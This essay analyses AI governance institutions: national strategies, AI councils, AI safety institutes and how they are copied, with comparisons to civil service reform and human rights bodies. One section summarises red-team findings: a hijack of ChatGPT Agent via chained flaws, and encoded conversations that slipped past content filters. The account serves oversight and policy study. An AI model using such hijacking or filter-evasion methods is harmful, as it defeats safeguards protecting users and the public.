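The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, launched a toolkit in 2026 that lets officials search for AI policies from around the world. The OECD (2026) promises "options a policymaker can use the same day". OECD's *Pilot for the AI Policy Toolkit* explains that the examples are not ranked or evaluated for how well they worked. This makes diplomatic sense, since few members would enjoy seeing their policies graded. But it means that officials can easily use the toolkit to copy what other governments have done, but can't use it to learn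 whether those policies helped.

In *Devising a Strategic Approach to Artificial Intelligence*, a World Bank handbook for policy makers, Bjurman Bergman and Appaya (2025) draw on more than 30 national strategies. They don't assume that every country needs a strategy, and they advise governments to adapt international principles to local conditions. They also name UNESCO, the United Nations Development Programme and the World Bank itself among the organisations that can help.

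An annex to the handbook contains sample terms of reference for a taskforce that will write an AI strategy for "Country X". A government fills in the number of years, the number of "pillars" and the deadlines. A steering committee appoints working groups, meets for two hours a month and submits the finished strategy for approval. The taskforce must identify drivers of AI growth and barriers to it, win support from industry and propose indicators of progress. The handbook discusses ethics, rights and harm elsewhere, but the sample terms mention none of them, so a government that copied only the annex would get a body for promoting AI.

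The template also appears to be a copy. It assigns one working group to consult people about "the DE strategy", an abbreviation the handbook never explains. "DE" probably stands for "digital economy" and was left over from terms of reference for a different kind of strategy. If the same phrase appeared in a government's decree, it would be clear without a statistical test that the wording came from this template.

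Governments that receive outside advice may still develop their AI strategies in different ways. According to Bjurman Bergman and Appaya, Egypt's Cabinet first formed a National Council for Artificial Intelligence, made up of officials and independent experts, to develop the strategy and oversee its implementation. Nigeria brought more than 120 people together for a four-day workshop that produced a draft. The Egyptian council had a continuing role after the strategy came out, while a workshop leaves no one responsible for checking later whether the promises were kept.

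### Canada: the first strategy and its councils

Canada could not have copied its 2017 AI strategy from another country, because no other country had one. Canadian researchers had done much of the early work on modern machine learning, and American companies were hiring them away. The government was responding to that problem rather than to any harm from AI. It committed C$125 million, mostly for research institutes and professors in Edmonton, Montreal and Toronto. The strategy funded some research on AI's effects on society but created no ethics body.

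The Canadian government set up an Advisory Council on Artificial Intelligence in May 2019 and asked it how to build on Canada's strengths, create growth and make sure that AI reflected Canadian values. The council consisted largely of researchers and business people and could only advise. Its working groups dealt with commercialising AI and with public awareness.

Canada's most important early rule on AI came from the Treasury Board, a cabinet committee that sets rules for the civil service. Its directive on automated decisions took effect in April 2019, a month before the government announced the advisory council, so the council cannot have caused it. The directive is binding on federal departments. A department that wants software to help decide, for example, who gets a visa must first assess the possible effects on people. The greater the effects, the more human involvement and outside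 review the directive requires.

The government introduced a broader bill, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, in June 2022. It would have placed duties on companies that build or run high-impact systems. The bill lapsed in January 2025 when the prime minister, Justin Trudeau, announced his resignation and suspended Parliament. His successor, Mark Carney, did not revive it. A Canadian expert told Schwab and colleagues that a general AI law was unlikely because the government's priority was commercialisation. The same expert thought that Canada's voluntary code for AI companies had little influence, since the major developers had not signed it.

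In early 2025 the Canadian government appointed new members to the 2019 council and set up a separate group to advise on safety. That September it gave a temporary task force 30 days to collect ideas for a new strategy, which appeared in June 2026. Prime Minister Carney appointed a new council of 13 members on 2 October 2026, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Prime Minister Carney launches new National Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It is not clear whether the government formally closed the 2019 council, but the new one covers the same topics and reports to a more powerful minister.

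The new council's remit begins with faster adoption of AI, "national champions" and computing infrastructure under Canadian control, followed by safety and the protection of democracy. Its members include Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who has warned for years that AI could escape human control, and Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar who studies AI governance. Other members include investors and company founders, such as Michelle Zatlyn of the internet company Cloudflare. A small team in the Privy Council Office, the prime minister's department, supports the council, and ministers remain accountable for decisions.

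The council was only two months old in early December, so it was too soon to expect it to have changed much. Bengio's membership could matter more than the council's remit, because it would embarrass the government if he resigned in protest.

### Chile and Kenya: advice from abroad, bills at home

Chile and Kenya both had outside help and drafted stricter laws than most rich countries have, but neither had passed one by the end of July 2026.

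| | Chile | Kenya |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy | 2021, updated in 2024 | 2025 |
| Outside help | UNESCO readiness assessment, completed in 2023 | German development agency and other partners; UNESCO readiness assessment |
| Bodies proposed | A technical advisory council, with enforcement by a data protection agency | An AI commissioner with enforcement powers |
| Bodies already at work | Consumer agency, national AI research centre | Data protection commissioner |
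| AI bill | Before the legislature since May 2024 | Introduced in February 2026 |
| General law that covers some AI | Consumer law; a new data protection law due to take effect on 1 December 2026 | Data Protection Act of 2019 |

Chile's science ministry published the country's AI policy in October 2021, after regional workshops and a public consultation. No scandal prompted the policy. In 2023 Chile became the first country to complete UNESCO's readiness assessment, and the government used the results when it updated the policy in May 2024, the same month it sent an AI bill to Congress. This is an unusually clear path from international advice to a draft law.

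The bill's content comes more from the EU than from UNESCO. One of two Chilean experts who spoke to Schwab and colleagues said the government's revised text was closely modelled on the EU's AI Act, and recalled that academics, companies and civil society groups had all opposed the revision at public hearings. Both experts said the government that took office in March 2026 had not supported the bill, and they did not expect it to get further in its present form. The advisory council it would create is still only a proposal.

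An older body, Chile's consumer agency, seems to have had more effect. It recommended that companies tell customers when they are dealing with AI. Industry resisted at first, but one of the experts reported that chatbots on Chilean shopping sites now identify themselves as AI. That would be the third rung of the ladder, although the evidence is one person's account. Companies may have listened because the agency already handled their customers' complaints.

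Kenya's government appointed its first AI body, a taskforce on AI and blockchain, in 2018. The taskforce reported a year later, but the national strategy did not appear until March 2025. Faveri and Bhasin note the ambition to make Kenya Africa's leading AI hub, so a wish for status was certainly part of the motive. Foreign partners also helped, so it is hard to say how much of the strategy was Kenya's own idea.

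As written, the Kenyan bill contains substantive requirements. AI developers would have to assess the risks of their systems, and a regulator would accredit AI auditors. Schwab and colleagues trace the idea of accrediting auditors to financial and standards regulation. Kenya's strategy also promises a channel for reporting serious AI incidents, but the government had not set one up by the time of their study.

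Kenyan institutions have stopped a technology company without using an AI law. In 2023 Worldcoin, a project co-founded by Sam Altman of OpenAI, offered Kenyans cryptocurrency in exchange for scans of their irises. The scans were meant to help people prove online that they are not AIs. The government suspended the project that August. In May 2025 the High Court ordered the company to delete the data because it had not properly assessed the risks or obtained valid consent, as the Data Protection Act requires. The Act predates Kenya's AI strategy by more than five years, and the case began with a complaint by a civil society group.

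Changes of government and opposition from industry seem to explain the stalled bills as much as borrowing does. A text written for the European Union may not suit Chile, but Canada wrote its own bill, with far more money and expertise, and that bill also failed to pass. Brazil's AI bill has been before its legislature for more than three years.

### Ethics washing or a first step

Faveri and Bhasin warn that strategies that adopt ethical language without acting on it risk becoming ethics washing. Defenders reply that governments need a first step, and that a strategy prepares officials and the public for a law.

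Schwab and colleagues provide the best evidence on both sides. They examined 20 jurisdictions where no company trains frontier AI models, including the EU. In each, they looked for rules on general-purpose AI in four areas: assessing large-scale risks, testing models, prohibiting certain uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. They recorded what the texts required as of 30 July 2026 and noted where a thorough search found nothing.

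Sixteen of the 20 jurisdictions had rules or recommendations in at least three of the four areas. But only 85 of the 382 provisions, or 22 percent, were in binding law, and the EU and Brazil accounted for more than half of those. Ten jurisdictions had no binding provisions, including Kenya, which had provisions in all four areas. Of 181 recommendations, only 32 came from a body that could enforce them and expected organisations to comply or explain why not, a private-sector requirement similar to the duty to respond.

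The new AI bodies are weaker still. Schwab and colleagues counted 31 public bodies created specifically for AI, and only four have enforcement powers: the EU's AI Office, two bodies in the United Arab Emirates, and Kenya's AI commissioner, a post that has only been proposed in a bill.

States have created many AI strategies and councils with very little binding force, but this does not prove ethics washing, which requires that somebody avoided a binding limit. Canada comes closest. A bill that would have set binding limits lapsed, and the government later appointed a council that puts AI adoption first. But the bill lapsed because a prime minister resigned, and the council came 21 months later. A critic would need evidence that ministers used the council to resist calls for a new law.

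Defenders of these strategies and councils can point to South Korea and the EU, where binding laws followed nonbinding commitments. South Korea published an AI strategy in 2019 and about five years later passed a framework law that requires AI companies to assess and manage risks. The law has been in force since January 2026. An expert group appointed by the European Commission published voluntary ethics guidelines in 2019, and the EU adopted its AI Act in 2024. This order alone does not show that the earlier commitments led to the laws.

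If five years is a reasonable time to allow between a strategy and the next step, Chile's time has just run out, and Canada's ran out in 2022, the year it introduced the bill that failed. Kenya has until 2030. Two successes are weak evidence for a five-year deadline, but anyone who defends a strategy as a first step should be willing to say when the second step is due.

The mapping also understates constraint in some places. It excludes general laws such as Kenya's Data Protection Act unless they deal specifically with general-purpose AI, so it leaves out the Worldcoin judgment. It also can't show how people treat a document. A Japanese expert told Schwab and colleagues that companies understand guidance from a ministry to mean "obey", though their data contain no binding provision for Japan. Guidance from the UAE's central bank has a similar effect, because a bank that ignores it risks losing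 its licence.

In those cases the government already had leverage over the organisations it was advising, which most AI councils lack. Kenya's commissioner would have it if Parliament passes the bill and then funds an office that can use it.

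## AI safety institutes: one model in many countries

An AI safety institute is a government body that employs engineers and scientists to test AI models. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, and other governments soon wanted one. Most AI councils, by contrast, consist of part-time members who discuss documents and write advice. Because an institute runs experiments, it can tell a minister what a model did, which a council can't. But it usually has no more power than a council to stop a company from releasing the model.

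### How a test works

A developer may let an institute test a model before its release. The company gives the institute's staff access over the internet, sometimes to a version it hasn't trained to refuse dangerous requests. One team might tell the model to break into a simulated computer network, known as a cyber range, and record how far it gets. *A troubling rogue AI incident shows why the U.K. AI Security Institute* (Kahn, 2026) describes the British institute as one of the only organisations with several such ranges. Another team might try to get round the model's safeguards, for example by disguising a request for help with a biological weapon. The staff send their findings to the company, which decides what to fix, when to release the model and how much to publish.

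Institutes also do research that doesn't require access to unreleased models. Britain's AI Security Institute compared the hacking ability of models anyone can download with that of closed models, which companies keep on their own servers. It found that two recent downloadable models performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. A ministry could use that lag to estimate how long it has to prepare before a dangerous ability becomes freely available.

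### Foundings and summits

The British institute grew out of a taskforce that the government had set up earlier in 2023. Britain and the United States both announced their institutes to coincide with the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in England, and later institutes also tended to be founded around the time of international meetings.

| Date | Founding | Nearest international event |
|---|---|---|
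| November 2023 | Britain and the United States announce institutes | Bletchley Park summit, the same week |
| February 2024 | Japan opens one inside a public technology agency | Bletchley, three months earlier |
| May 2024 | Singapore gives the role to an existing university centre | Seoul summit, the same week |
| November 2024 | Canada and South Korea open theirs | First meeting of the institutes' network, in San Francisco |
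| January 2025 | India and France announce theirs | Paris summit, the following month |
| November 2025 | Australia announces one | Network meeting in San Diego, the following month |
| June 2026 | Germany decides to found one | Network meeting in Seoul, the following month |

These dates match the summits more closely than they match any harm at home. A summit gives a head of government a deadline for having something to announce, and an institute is easier to set up and less controversial than a law. The Australian and German decisions fit this explanation less well, because the meetings closest to them in time were technical ones held alongside research conferences. All the governments were also watching AI improve quickly, which was one reason for the summits themselves.

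Germany's case is the best documented. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, ten countries and the European Union signed a statement of intent supporting the creation of such institutes. *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei et al., 2026) describes the German decision as carrying out that commitment and taking inspiration from the British institute. Germany waited until 2026, when it could see what the British staff had achieved. Japan opened its institute three months after the Bletchley summit, when it could see only an announcement. Learning from results is therefore a plausible explanation for Germany's decision but not for Japan's.

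Nobody has a firm count of the institutes. Kahn writes that the British one has served as a model for the American one and at least ten others, "from Kenya to Canada". Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) count ten other countries in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* and say Britain often helped. The international network has ten members including Britain, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. But a government can join without having an institute, as Australia did a year before it announced one, and India has an institute but is not on the list.

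### What each government built

The bodies differ much more than their names suggest.

| Body | Legal basis and home | Money and staff | Access to unreleased models | Power to demand or block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | No statute; Cabinet Office | About $80 million a year; more than 100 technical staff | Regular, by voluntary agreement | None |
| United States | No statute of its own; part of NIST | $10 million a year | By voluntary agreement | None |
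| Japan | Part of the Information-technology Promotion Agency | About 30 staff in 2025 | No regular access known | None |
| Canada | Part of the industry ministry | C$50 million over five years | No regular access known | None |
| South Korea | Named in the AI framework law; part of a state research institute | About 30 staff planned | No regular access known | None of its own |
| Germany | Decision of the National Security Council; based at two existing agencies | Draws on those agencies' capacity | None yet known | None |
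| EU AI Office | AI Act; part of the European Commission | More than 125 staff in 2025 | Can demand it | Can fine developers and restrict models |

*Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, puts the US center's budget at about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. So the United States spends far less than Britain on testing the leading developers' models, even though it has most of those developers and Britain has few.

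Britain built a new testing organisation, and the United States built a smaller one. Several other governments gave the name "AI safety institute" to existing organisations. Singapore's institute is the Digital Trust Centre, set up at Nanyang Technological University in 2022. France's is a collaboration between existing public bodies, including the cybersecurity agency and the national measurement laboratory, and has no legal personality. India's institute distributes projects among universities and other research institutions.

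AI safety institutes are hard to compare because a government can announce one without hiring anyone, by giving the name to an existing body. That body may still be better at testing than a new institute if, for example, it is a measurement laboratory that has tested products for decades.

Germany began in the same way. Its "virtual" institute relies on the federal cybersecurity office and the federal network regulator, and a ministry spokesperson said in early August 2026 that this core was already working. The National Security Council seems to have been thinking mainly of cyberattacks. The ministry has since promised a second phase with more staff and a broader remit that will include AI's opportunities as well as its risks. Pralle and colleagues suggest making the institute a limited company owned by the federal government, partly to allow more flexible pay. Pay is a serious difficulty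 for anyone copying the British model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the British institute with bringing top technical people into government despite paying less than the private sector, but a country that copies its structure may not be able to hire the same kind of people.

The EU's AI Office has the capacity of a safety institute but doesn't call itself one. It represents the EU in the network and is the only body in the table that can require a developer to hand over a model for testing. Since August 2026, the AI Act has also allowed it to fine developers of general-purpose models.

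Copying another institute's testing tools looks more useful than copying a statute. The British institute's staff wrote Inspect, a program for testing models, and made it free for anyone to use. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes use it, as do independent testers, including some in the United States. An institute that runs Inspect has copied a way of working, and its staff will soon notice if the method fails. UNESCO's bioethics programme had no comparable way to check whether a new committee was functioning. But institutes that share tools may miss the same problems.

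The network helps to spread such methods. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) describes the list of agreed practices and open questions on automated testing that the network published in February 2026. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the network's first full guide to good practice followed in July, when members met in Seoul. This is DiMaggio and Powell's normative pressure, in a field whose professional standards are still being written. Members can agree on methods but want different things from them. The British government says that trust in AI will help people to adopt it, while NIST says that the American centre takes part to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence".

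### Who followed when the names changed

Both original institutes dropped the word "safety" from their names in 2025. If other governments had founded theirs mainly to resemble prestigious states, one might expect them to copy the new names too.

In February 2025 British ministers renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. They said it would concentrate on serious risks, such as the use of AI to carry out cyberattacks or help make weapons, and would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. On 3 June the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that the US AI Safety Institute had become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, quotes him as saying that people had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". In December 2025 the International Network of AI Safety Institutes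 became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain took over as its coordinator.

Individual governments mostly did not follow. Australia called its new body an AI Safety Institute nine months after Britain had abandoned the name. Germany chose "AI Safety and Security Institute". There is no sign that Canada, Japan, Singapore or South Korea renamed theirs, and in South Korea the name is in the law. The network's change may owe more to politics than to imitation, because it needed a name acceptable to the American government, which was hosting the meeting.

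This is weak evidence that the copies had become independent. A government can copy an institution for prestige and then stop paying attention to the original. The American change also came from a domestic political dispute that other countries did not share.

### What changed in the work

Observers disagreed from the start about whether renaming the American institute mattered. A few days before the change, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported that a draft press release gave the body largely the same responsibilities as before. The name in that headline was not the final one. MacKenzie, writing for an advocacy group in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, welcomed "the continuation of the Institute’s core mission under a new name". Carvao (2025) saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability to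 speed and global competitiveness.

The centre kept its voluntary agreements with developers and became industry's main contact in the government for testing, according to SSTI, an organisation that follows innovation policy. But it also took on the job of guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", according to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. This trade-policy role could discourage the centre from publishing results that foreign regulators might use. In September 2025 the centre published an evaluation that found models from the Chinese company DeepSeek easier to hijack than American ones. The evaluation also compared prices, and Lutnick presented it as proof of American dominance.

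The more damaging changes came in 2026, while the centre's name stayed the same. The government hired a director in April and fired him within days. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). By August the centre had stopped publishing its reports on the safety of particular models, and members of Congress were asking why.

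The centre was then renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), probably because of an order President Trump issued in September. The order requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" in everything except statutory documents. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that the order defines the new term as whatever existing law calls artificial intelligence.

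As of early December 2026, the centre has no permanent head, so the director of NIST also runs it. It still produces guidance on methods, and on 24 November it asked for comments on NIST's draft *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which is about measuring how much AI adds to what people can do without it. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Critics fear political appointees could soften the findings to suit the industry, while others hope the connection will bring the centre more influence and money.

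The British institute has also moved closer to the centre of government, with fewer complaints. When the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished the technology department in July, the institute moved to the Cabinet Office. Its new director, Henry de Zoete, helped devise it in 2023 as an adviser to Rishi Sunak. In September the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that the institute's new vice-chair would also be security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce. Being so close to ministers may help the institute get their attention, but it may also make it harder for the institute to embarrass them.

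Both institutes kept testing models after dropping the word "safety" from their names, so the word was a poor guide to their work. The American centre stopped publishing reports more than a year after the change. Its budget, its publications and how long its directors stay are better evidence of its condition than either change of name.

### Flaws that developers fixed

There is better evidence of constraint for the institutes than for most ethics councils, because testers can check whether a software flaw is exploitable. The clearest American case comes from the summer of 2025, soon after the American centre's first change of name. Its staff found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a system OpenAI had released to operate a computer on a user's behalf, and combined them with a method of hijacking the agent. An attacker could then have taken control of the computer the agent was using and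 impersonated the user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day.

The British institute also tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological weapons. OpenAI said in September 2025 that the institute had sent it more than a dozen detailed reports, and that some had led it to change its software, its enforcement of its rules or the training of its automatic filters. Anthropic said the same month that British and American testers had found ways to encode a harmful conversation so that its filters didn't recognise it. It said it had redesigned the safeguard to deal with the whole class of attack instead of just blocking the individual examples.

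These cases reach the third rung of the ladder. The company made a change after an outside tester showed that a protection failed, and it is fairly clear that the flaw would otherwise have remained, at least for a while. But the accounts come mainly from the developers, who chose what to disclose and had reason to look cooperative. Developers also want to fix such flaws, since a hijacked agent is bad for business. The cases show that companies accept help, but not that an institute can make them do something they would rather not do.

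In November 2024 the British and American institutes published their joint tests of a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, four weeks after Anthropic had released it. Testers could routinely get round the safeguards they tried, which the British institute noted was also true of other companies' models. No developer is widely known to have postponed a release because an institute's test went badly.

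Outsiders have to rely on what the institutes and the companies tell them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say the British institute has identified "dozens of vulnerabilities" in models before release, but their source is the annual report of the department that ran the institute. The figure also doesn't show how many of the flaws the developers fixed. Kahn argues that the institute deserves far more scrutiny, partly because of a recent incident with a rogue AI. Few people outside the companies can provide that scrutiny, because the details of a working attack usually have to stay secret.

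### Who controls access

The main objection to the institutes is that firms control the tests they volunteer for. A firm chooses which model to share, how long the testers have and whether they see the version without safeguards, and it can decline the next test. Institutes that depend on firms' goodwill have reason to be polite in public, and the public learns much of what they find from reports that the developers themselves write.

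A firm's own government could also interfere. In September 2026 the White House asked American developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, not to give new models to the British institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews. The request lasted 17 days, by Cavanaugh and Camilleri's count. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters report carried by the Straits Times and based on one in the Telegraph, said on 12 October that the administration had dropped it. Britain had the larger and better-funded institute but no legal means to insist on access, whereas an embryology inspector who was refused entry to a British clinic could threaten its licence.

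Defenders of voluntary testing reply that developers share more with scientists who can't punish them. German interest groups made this argument when they asked for the new institute to be clearly separate from the regulators. They have a point, because a company that expected a fine for every flaw would have little reason to let anyone look for flaws early or to give testers a model without its safeguards.

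Defenders also say that technical findings can inform legislation. A parliament that wants to require tests needs to know which tests work, and a regulator needs people who can tell a good result from a bad one. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed an American agency to set standards for AI and license it. Kahn thinks the British institute might offer some inspiration for such an agency, although he has doubts about the financial regulator that Hassabis wants to copy.

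This reply is strongest in the European Union, where the law already exists. Germany intends its institute to cooperate with the AI Office on testing and to leave enforcement to that office and the national authorities. A German tester who found a dangerous flaw could therefore report it to an office with the power to act, although the arrangement is too new to have produced a known case. British testers have no such office to report to. The Labour Party promised in its 2024 manifesto to place binding rules on the few companies that develop the most powerful models, but more than two years later the British institute has no right to see a model before its release.

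## What larger samples show about copied institutions

There are too few national ethics bodies, and they differ too much, for researchers to separate the effect of a body's origin from the effects of money, politics and timing. Researchers in other fields have had more cases to compare. Hundreds of American cities adopted merit rules for their employees, most states have ratified human rights treaties, and almost 120 countries have founded human rights institutions. In each field, some governments acted early and others only after doing so had become respectable.

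### Civil service reform in American cities

In the nineteenth century, the winners of an American city election could usually give city jobs to their supporters and dismiss everyone else. Civil service reform required applicants to take exams and banned dismissals for political reasons. In 1983 the sociologists Pamela Tolbert and Lynne Zucker published what became the standard study of how the reform spread, which covered 167 cities from 1880 to 1935. They recorded when each city adopted the reform and tested how well a city's characteristics predicted adoption in successive periods.

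New York, Massachusetts and Ohio required their cities to adopt civil service, and those cities did so quickly. Elsewhere the reform spread slowly, and until about 1915 local conditions helped to predict which cities adopted it. *Civil Service Adoption in America* (Anzia and Trounstine 2024) reports that the early adopters tended to be larger and to have a larger middle class, which Tolbert and Zucker measured by low shares of manufacturing workers and illiterate people. After about 1915, these characteristics no longer predicted adoption.

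Tolbert and Zucker concluded that the early cities adopted civil service to solve problems of their own, while the later ones adopted it because people had come to expect it of a proper city. Having a problem that a reform addresses should lead a city to adopt it sooner if the city wants to solve the problem, but should make little difference if the city wants to look respectable.

This is good but indirect evidence that motives changed. Tolbert and Zucker inferred that legitimacy mattered because the local conditions they measured did not explain later adoptions, so they could have mistaken any unmeasured local cause for legitimacy. Two later studies found such causes. Ruhil (2003), in *Urban Armageddon or Politics as Usual?*, studied 252 cities from 1900 to 1940 with a duration analysis, which estimates how likely a city without a reform is to adopt it next. State and city factors, including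 the length of politicians' terms and the share of residents born abroad, largely determined when and where reform happened. An average over forty years could still hide a decline in the importance of local conditions, but the result makes it harder to believe that later cities adopted reforms simply because they were fashionable.

The other study, by Anzia and Trounstine, considered the employees, who had the most to gain. They collected data on more than 1,000 municipal governments and found that those with early firefighters' organisations were significantly more likely to adopt civil service in the first decades of the twentieth century. In Salem, Oregon, firefighters dropped leaflets across the city in 1932 to promote a civil service ordinance. Anzia and Trounstine concede that it is difficult to isolate the cause, since the same local politics might have produced both the organisations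 and the reform. But a city that adopted civil service late, under pressure from its firefighters, had a local reason that Tolbert and Zucker's measures would have missed.

Even if late adopters were only imitating other cities, their reforms may have worked as well as those of early adopters. Tolbert and Zucker studied when cities adopted civil service, not what it did afterwards. To show that late copies failed, they would have needed evidence such as how many police officers lost their jobs after a change of mayor in early and late cities. A hiring exam can stop a mayor from giving jobs to relatives whether the city introduced it to fight corruption or to look modern. Many early systems covered only some departments, usually police and fire, so even an early city that sincerely wanted reform could have adopted a narrow version.

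Cities also rarely abolished civil service once they had it. Employees had a reason to defend it. In Scranton, Pennsylvania, in 1926, the mayor threatened to dismiss firefighters to make room for new hires, and their union said it was ready to protect them. Few people have a comparable personal stake in whether a minister follows an ethics committee's advice.

### Human rights treaties

The human rights studies do measure what happened afterwards. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui (2005), in *Human Rights in a Globalizing World*, examined 153 states from 1976 to 1999. They counted how many of six United Nations treaties each state had ratified and scored its repression each year on a five-point scale covering political murder, torture, disappearances and political imprisonment. The scores came mainly from the US State Department's annual reports. They used ordered probit, a statistical method for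 ranked categories, and controlled for each state's wealth, trade, population, level of democracy and repression the year before.

States that had ratified more treaties treated their citizens worse. In Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui's main model, each extra treaty was associated with a change of −0.069 in a state's respect for rights (standard error 0.02). Because these units are hard to interpret, they convert the result into probabilities. An average autocracy with a typical number of links to international campaign groups had a 28 percent chance of widespread repression if it had ratified no treaties and a 42 percent chance if it had ratified all six. For a democracy, the chance was 18 percent with no treaties and 30 percent with all six.

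They proposed that governments may use ratification as a shield, because it earns them legitimacy while the treaties have no means of enforcement. This would be worse than ordinary decoupling, because the formal commitment would worsen practice rather than leave it unchanged.

The evidence for harm is weaker than these probabilities suggest. The estimate shrank to −0.043 when the model included a distinction between the years before and after the end of the Cold War. With a separate baseline for each year, to remove changes that affected all countries at once, it was −0.034 with a standard error of 0.024, too uncertain to distinguish from zero. That version also left out the previous year's repression, so the two models differ in more than one way. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui also say they cannot tell whether ratification encouraged repression or merely failed to stop states that were already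 getting worse. It is safer to conclude that ratification brought no visible improvement.

Even that depends on the State Department having applied the same standard throughout. If its staff looked harder for torture in 1999 than in 1978, a country that had not changed would seem to have become more repressive as it ratified more treaties. To check for this, Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui drew a random sample of 15 countries, 14 of which had ratified the convention against torture, and measured the State Department's passages on torture three years before ratification, in the year itself and three years after. They found no systematic increase in reporting.

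Their own figures are some evidence against this. The passage was longer three years after ratification than three years before in 11 of the 14 countries, and the average length roughly doubled, from 256 words to 551. Worse abuses could explain longer passages, but the passage also grew in all eight countries whose repression score was the same at both dates. This is what one would expect if the monitors were becoming more thorough, though fourteen countries are a small sample and a longer report does not always lead to a harsher score.

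The political scientist Christopher Fariss developed this objection in 2014. He argued that monitors had come to look for abuse in more places and classify more acts as abuse, and he built a statistical model that allowed their standard to change. In his results, respect for human rights had improved over time, and ratifying the convention against torture was associated with better practice rather than worse. These results don't prove that the convention helped, because the model has to estimate the changing standard from incomplete records, but they are a serious reason to doubt that it did harm.

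More encouragingly, Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui also found that states whose citizens belonged to more international campaign groups and other non-governmental organisations repressed those citizens less. This fits the Soviet Union's experience after the Helsinki Final Act. But the model estimates the effects of treaties and of these organisations separately, so it does not test whether having a treaty to use helps campaigners. Joining such groups is also safer where governments repress less, which could produce the same pattern.

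Beth Simmons, another political scientist, came closer to testing this in her 2009 book *Mobilizing for Human Rights*. She found that human rights treaties helped most in countries that were neither stable democracies nor stable autocracies. People in a stable democracy usually have other ways to protect their rights, and people in a harsh dictatorship cannot safely use a treaty in court or in public. People in the countries between have a reason to use a treaty and some chance of success.

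### Human rights institutions

A national human rights institution is a public commission or ombudsman that a state sets up to protect human rights, so it resembles an ethics committee more than a treaty does. Many of these institutions hear individual complaints, and many review legislation. In 1993, the UN General Assembly endorsed a non-binding model for them, known as the Paris Principles.

In 2013 the sociologists Wade Cole and Francisco Ramirez published *Conditional Decoupling*, an analysis of national human rights institutions using data from 1981 to 2004. It covered more than 120 countries, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Education, which interviewed Ramirez. Torture, unlawful killing and arbitrary imprisonment declined in countries that founded such an institution, but only after about five years. The decline occurred whether or not the founders seemed sincere. Civil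 and political rights, such as voting and free speech, did not improve.

Recorded abuses rose at first. Ramirez attributes the rise to better reporting, and compares it to the way a new sexual harassment policy makes people more willing to complain. This explanation is plausible, but it allows an increase to count as better reporting and a decrease as better behaviour, even though both come from the same kind of record. Evidence that doesn't depend on complaints, such as deaths in custody, would help show whether abuse itself increased early on.

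Ramirez's example of a body founded for appearances is Indonesia's human rights commission. President Suharto, a dictator, created it in 1993, just before an international conference, and appointed generals to it. The members took the work more seriously than critics expected and began to identify prisoners held without a clear charge or trial. Five years later, Ramirez says, abuses had decreased overall.

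Suharto resigned in May 1998, almost exactly five years after he founded the commission. A 1999 law then strengthened it, according to *Human rights of persons with mental illness in Indonesia*. The fall of the dictatorship could easily have reduced abuses without the commission's help, so the members' work on prisoners while Suharto was still in power is better evidence than the later decline in abuses. That work shows that a commission founded for appearances can start to do its job, but it doesn't show how many prisoners went free as a result.

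### How a useless body can look effective

The more general problem is selection bias. Governments choose whether to found a human rights institution, and those that do may differ from the others in ways that also affect the result. After Argentina's military dictatorship ended, for example, the new government founded a commission to investigate past abuses. The end of the dictatorship would have reduced torture even without a commission.

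As a hypothetical example, suppose that 100 countries each have 100 cases of torture a year. In half of them, a change of government is already reducing torture, and after five years each will have 60 cases a year. The other half will still have 100 each. The improving countries are more likely to found a commission, but the commissions have no effect.

| Invented example | With a commission | Without one |
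|---|---|---|
| Improving countries, 60 cases each after five years | 40 countries | 10 countries |
| Unchanged countries, 100 cases each after five years | 10 countries | 40 countries |
| Average after five years | 68 cases | 92 cases |

The useless commissions seem to have prevented 24 cases a year in each country. Comparing each country with its own past does not remove the error, because the average fell by 32 cases where there was a commission and by 8 where there was none, again a difference of 24. The error disappears only when a researcher compares improving countries with other improving countries, because they all have 60 cases. That requires knowing which countries would have improved anyway, which is usually the hardest thing to find out.

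The bias can also run the other way. If governments found commissions mainly when abuses are getting worse and criticism is growing, a useful commission may look useless or even harmful. But a country that founds an ethics committee in its worst year for research scandals will probably have fewer the next year, whatever the committee does, because an exceptionally bad year is usually followed by a more ordinary one.

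### Whether design matters more than origin

In *Architects of Their Own Making*, Linos and Pegram (2016) found that human rights institutions founded after the UN endorsed them had just as many safeguards as those founded before, including a basis in law, secure terms for members and adequate funding. The later institutions were therefore no weaker on paper, even though the UN had made such bodies fashionable by then. This suggests that an institution's origin doesn't determine how well it works.

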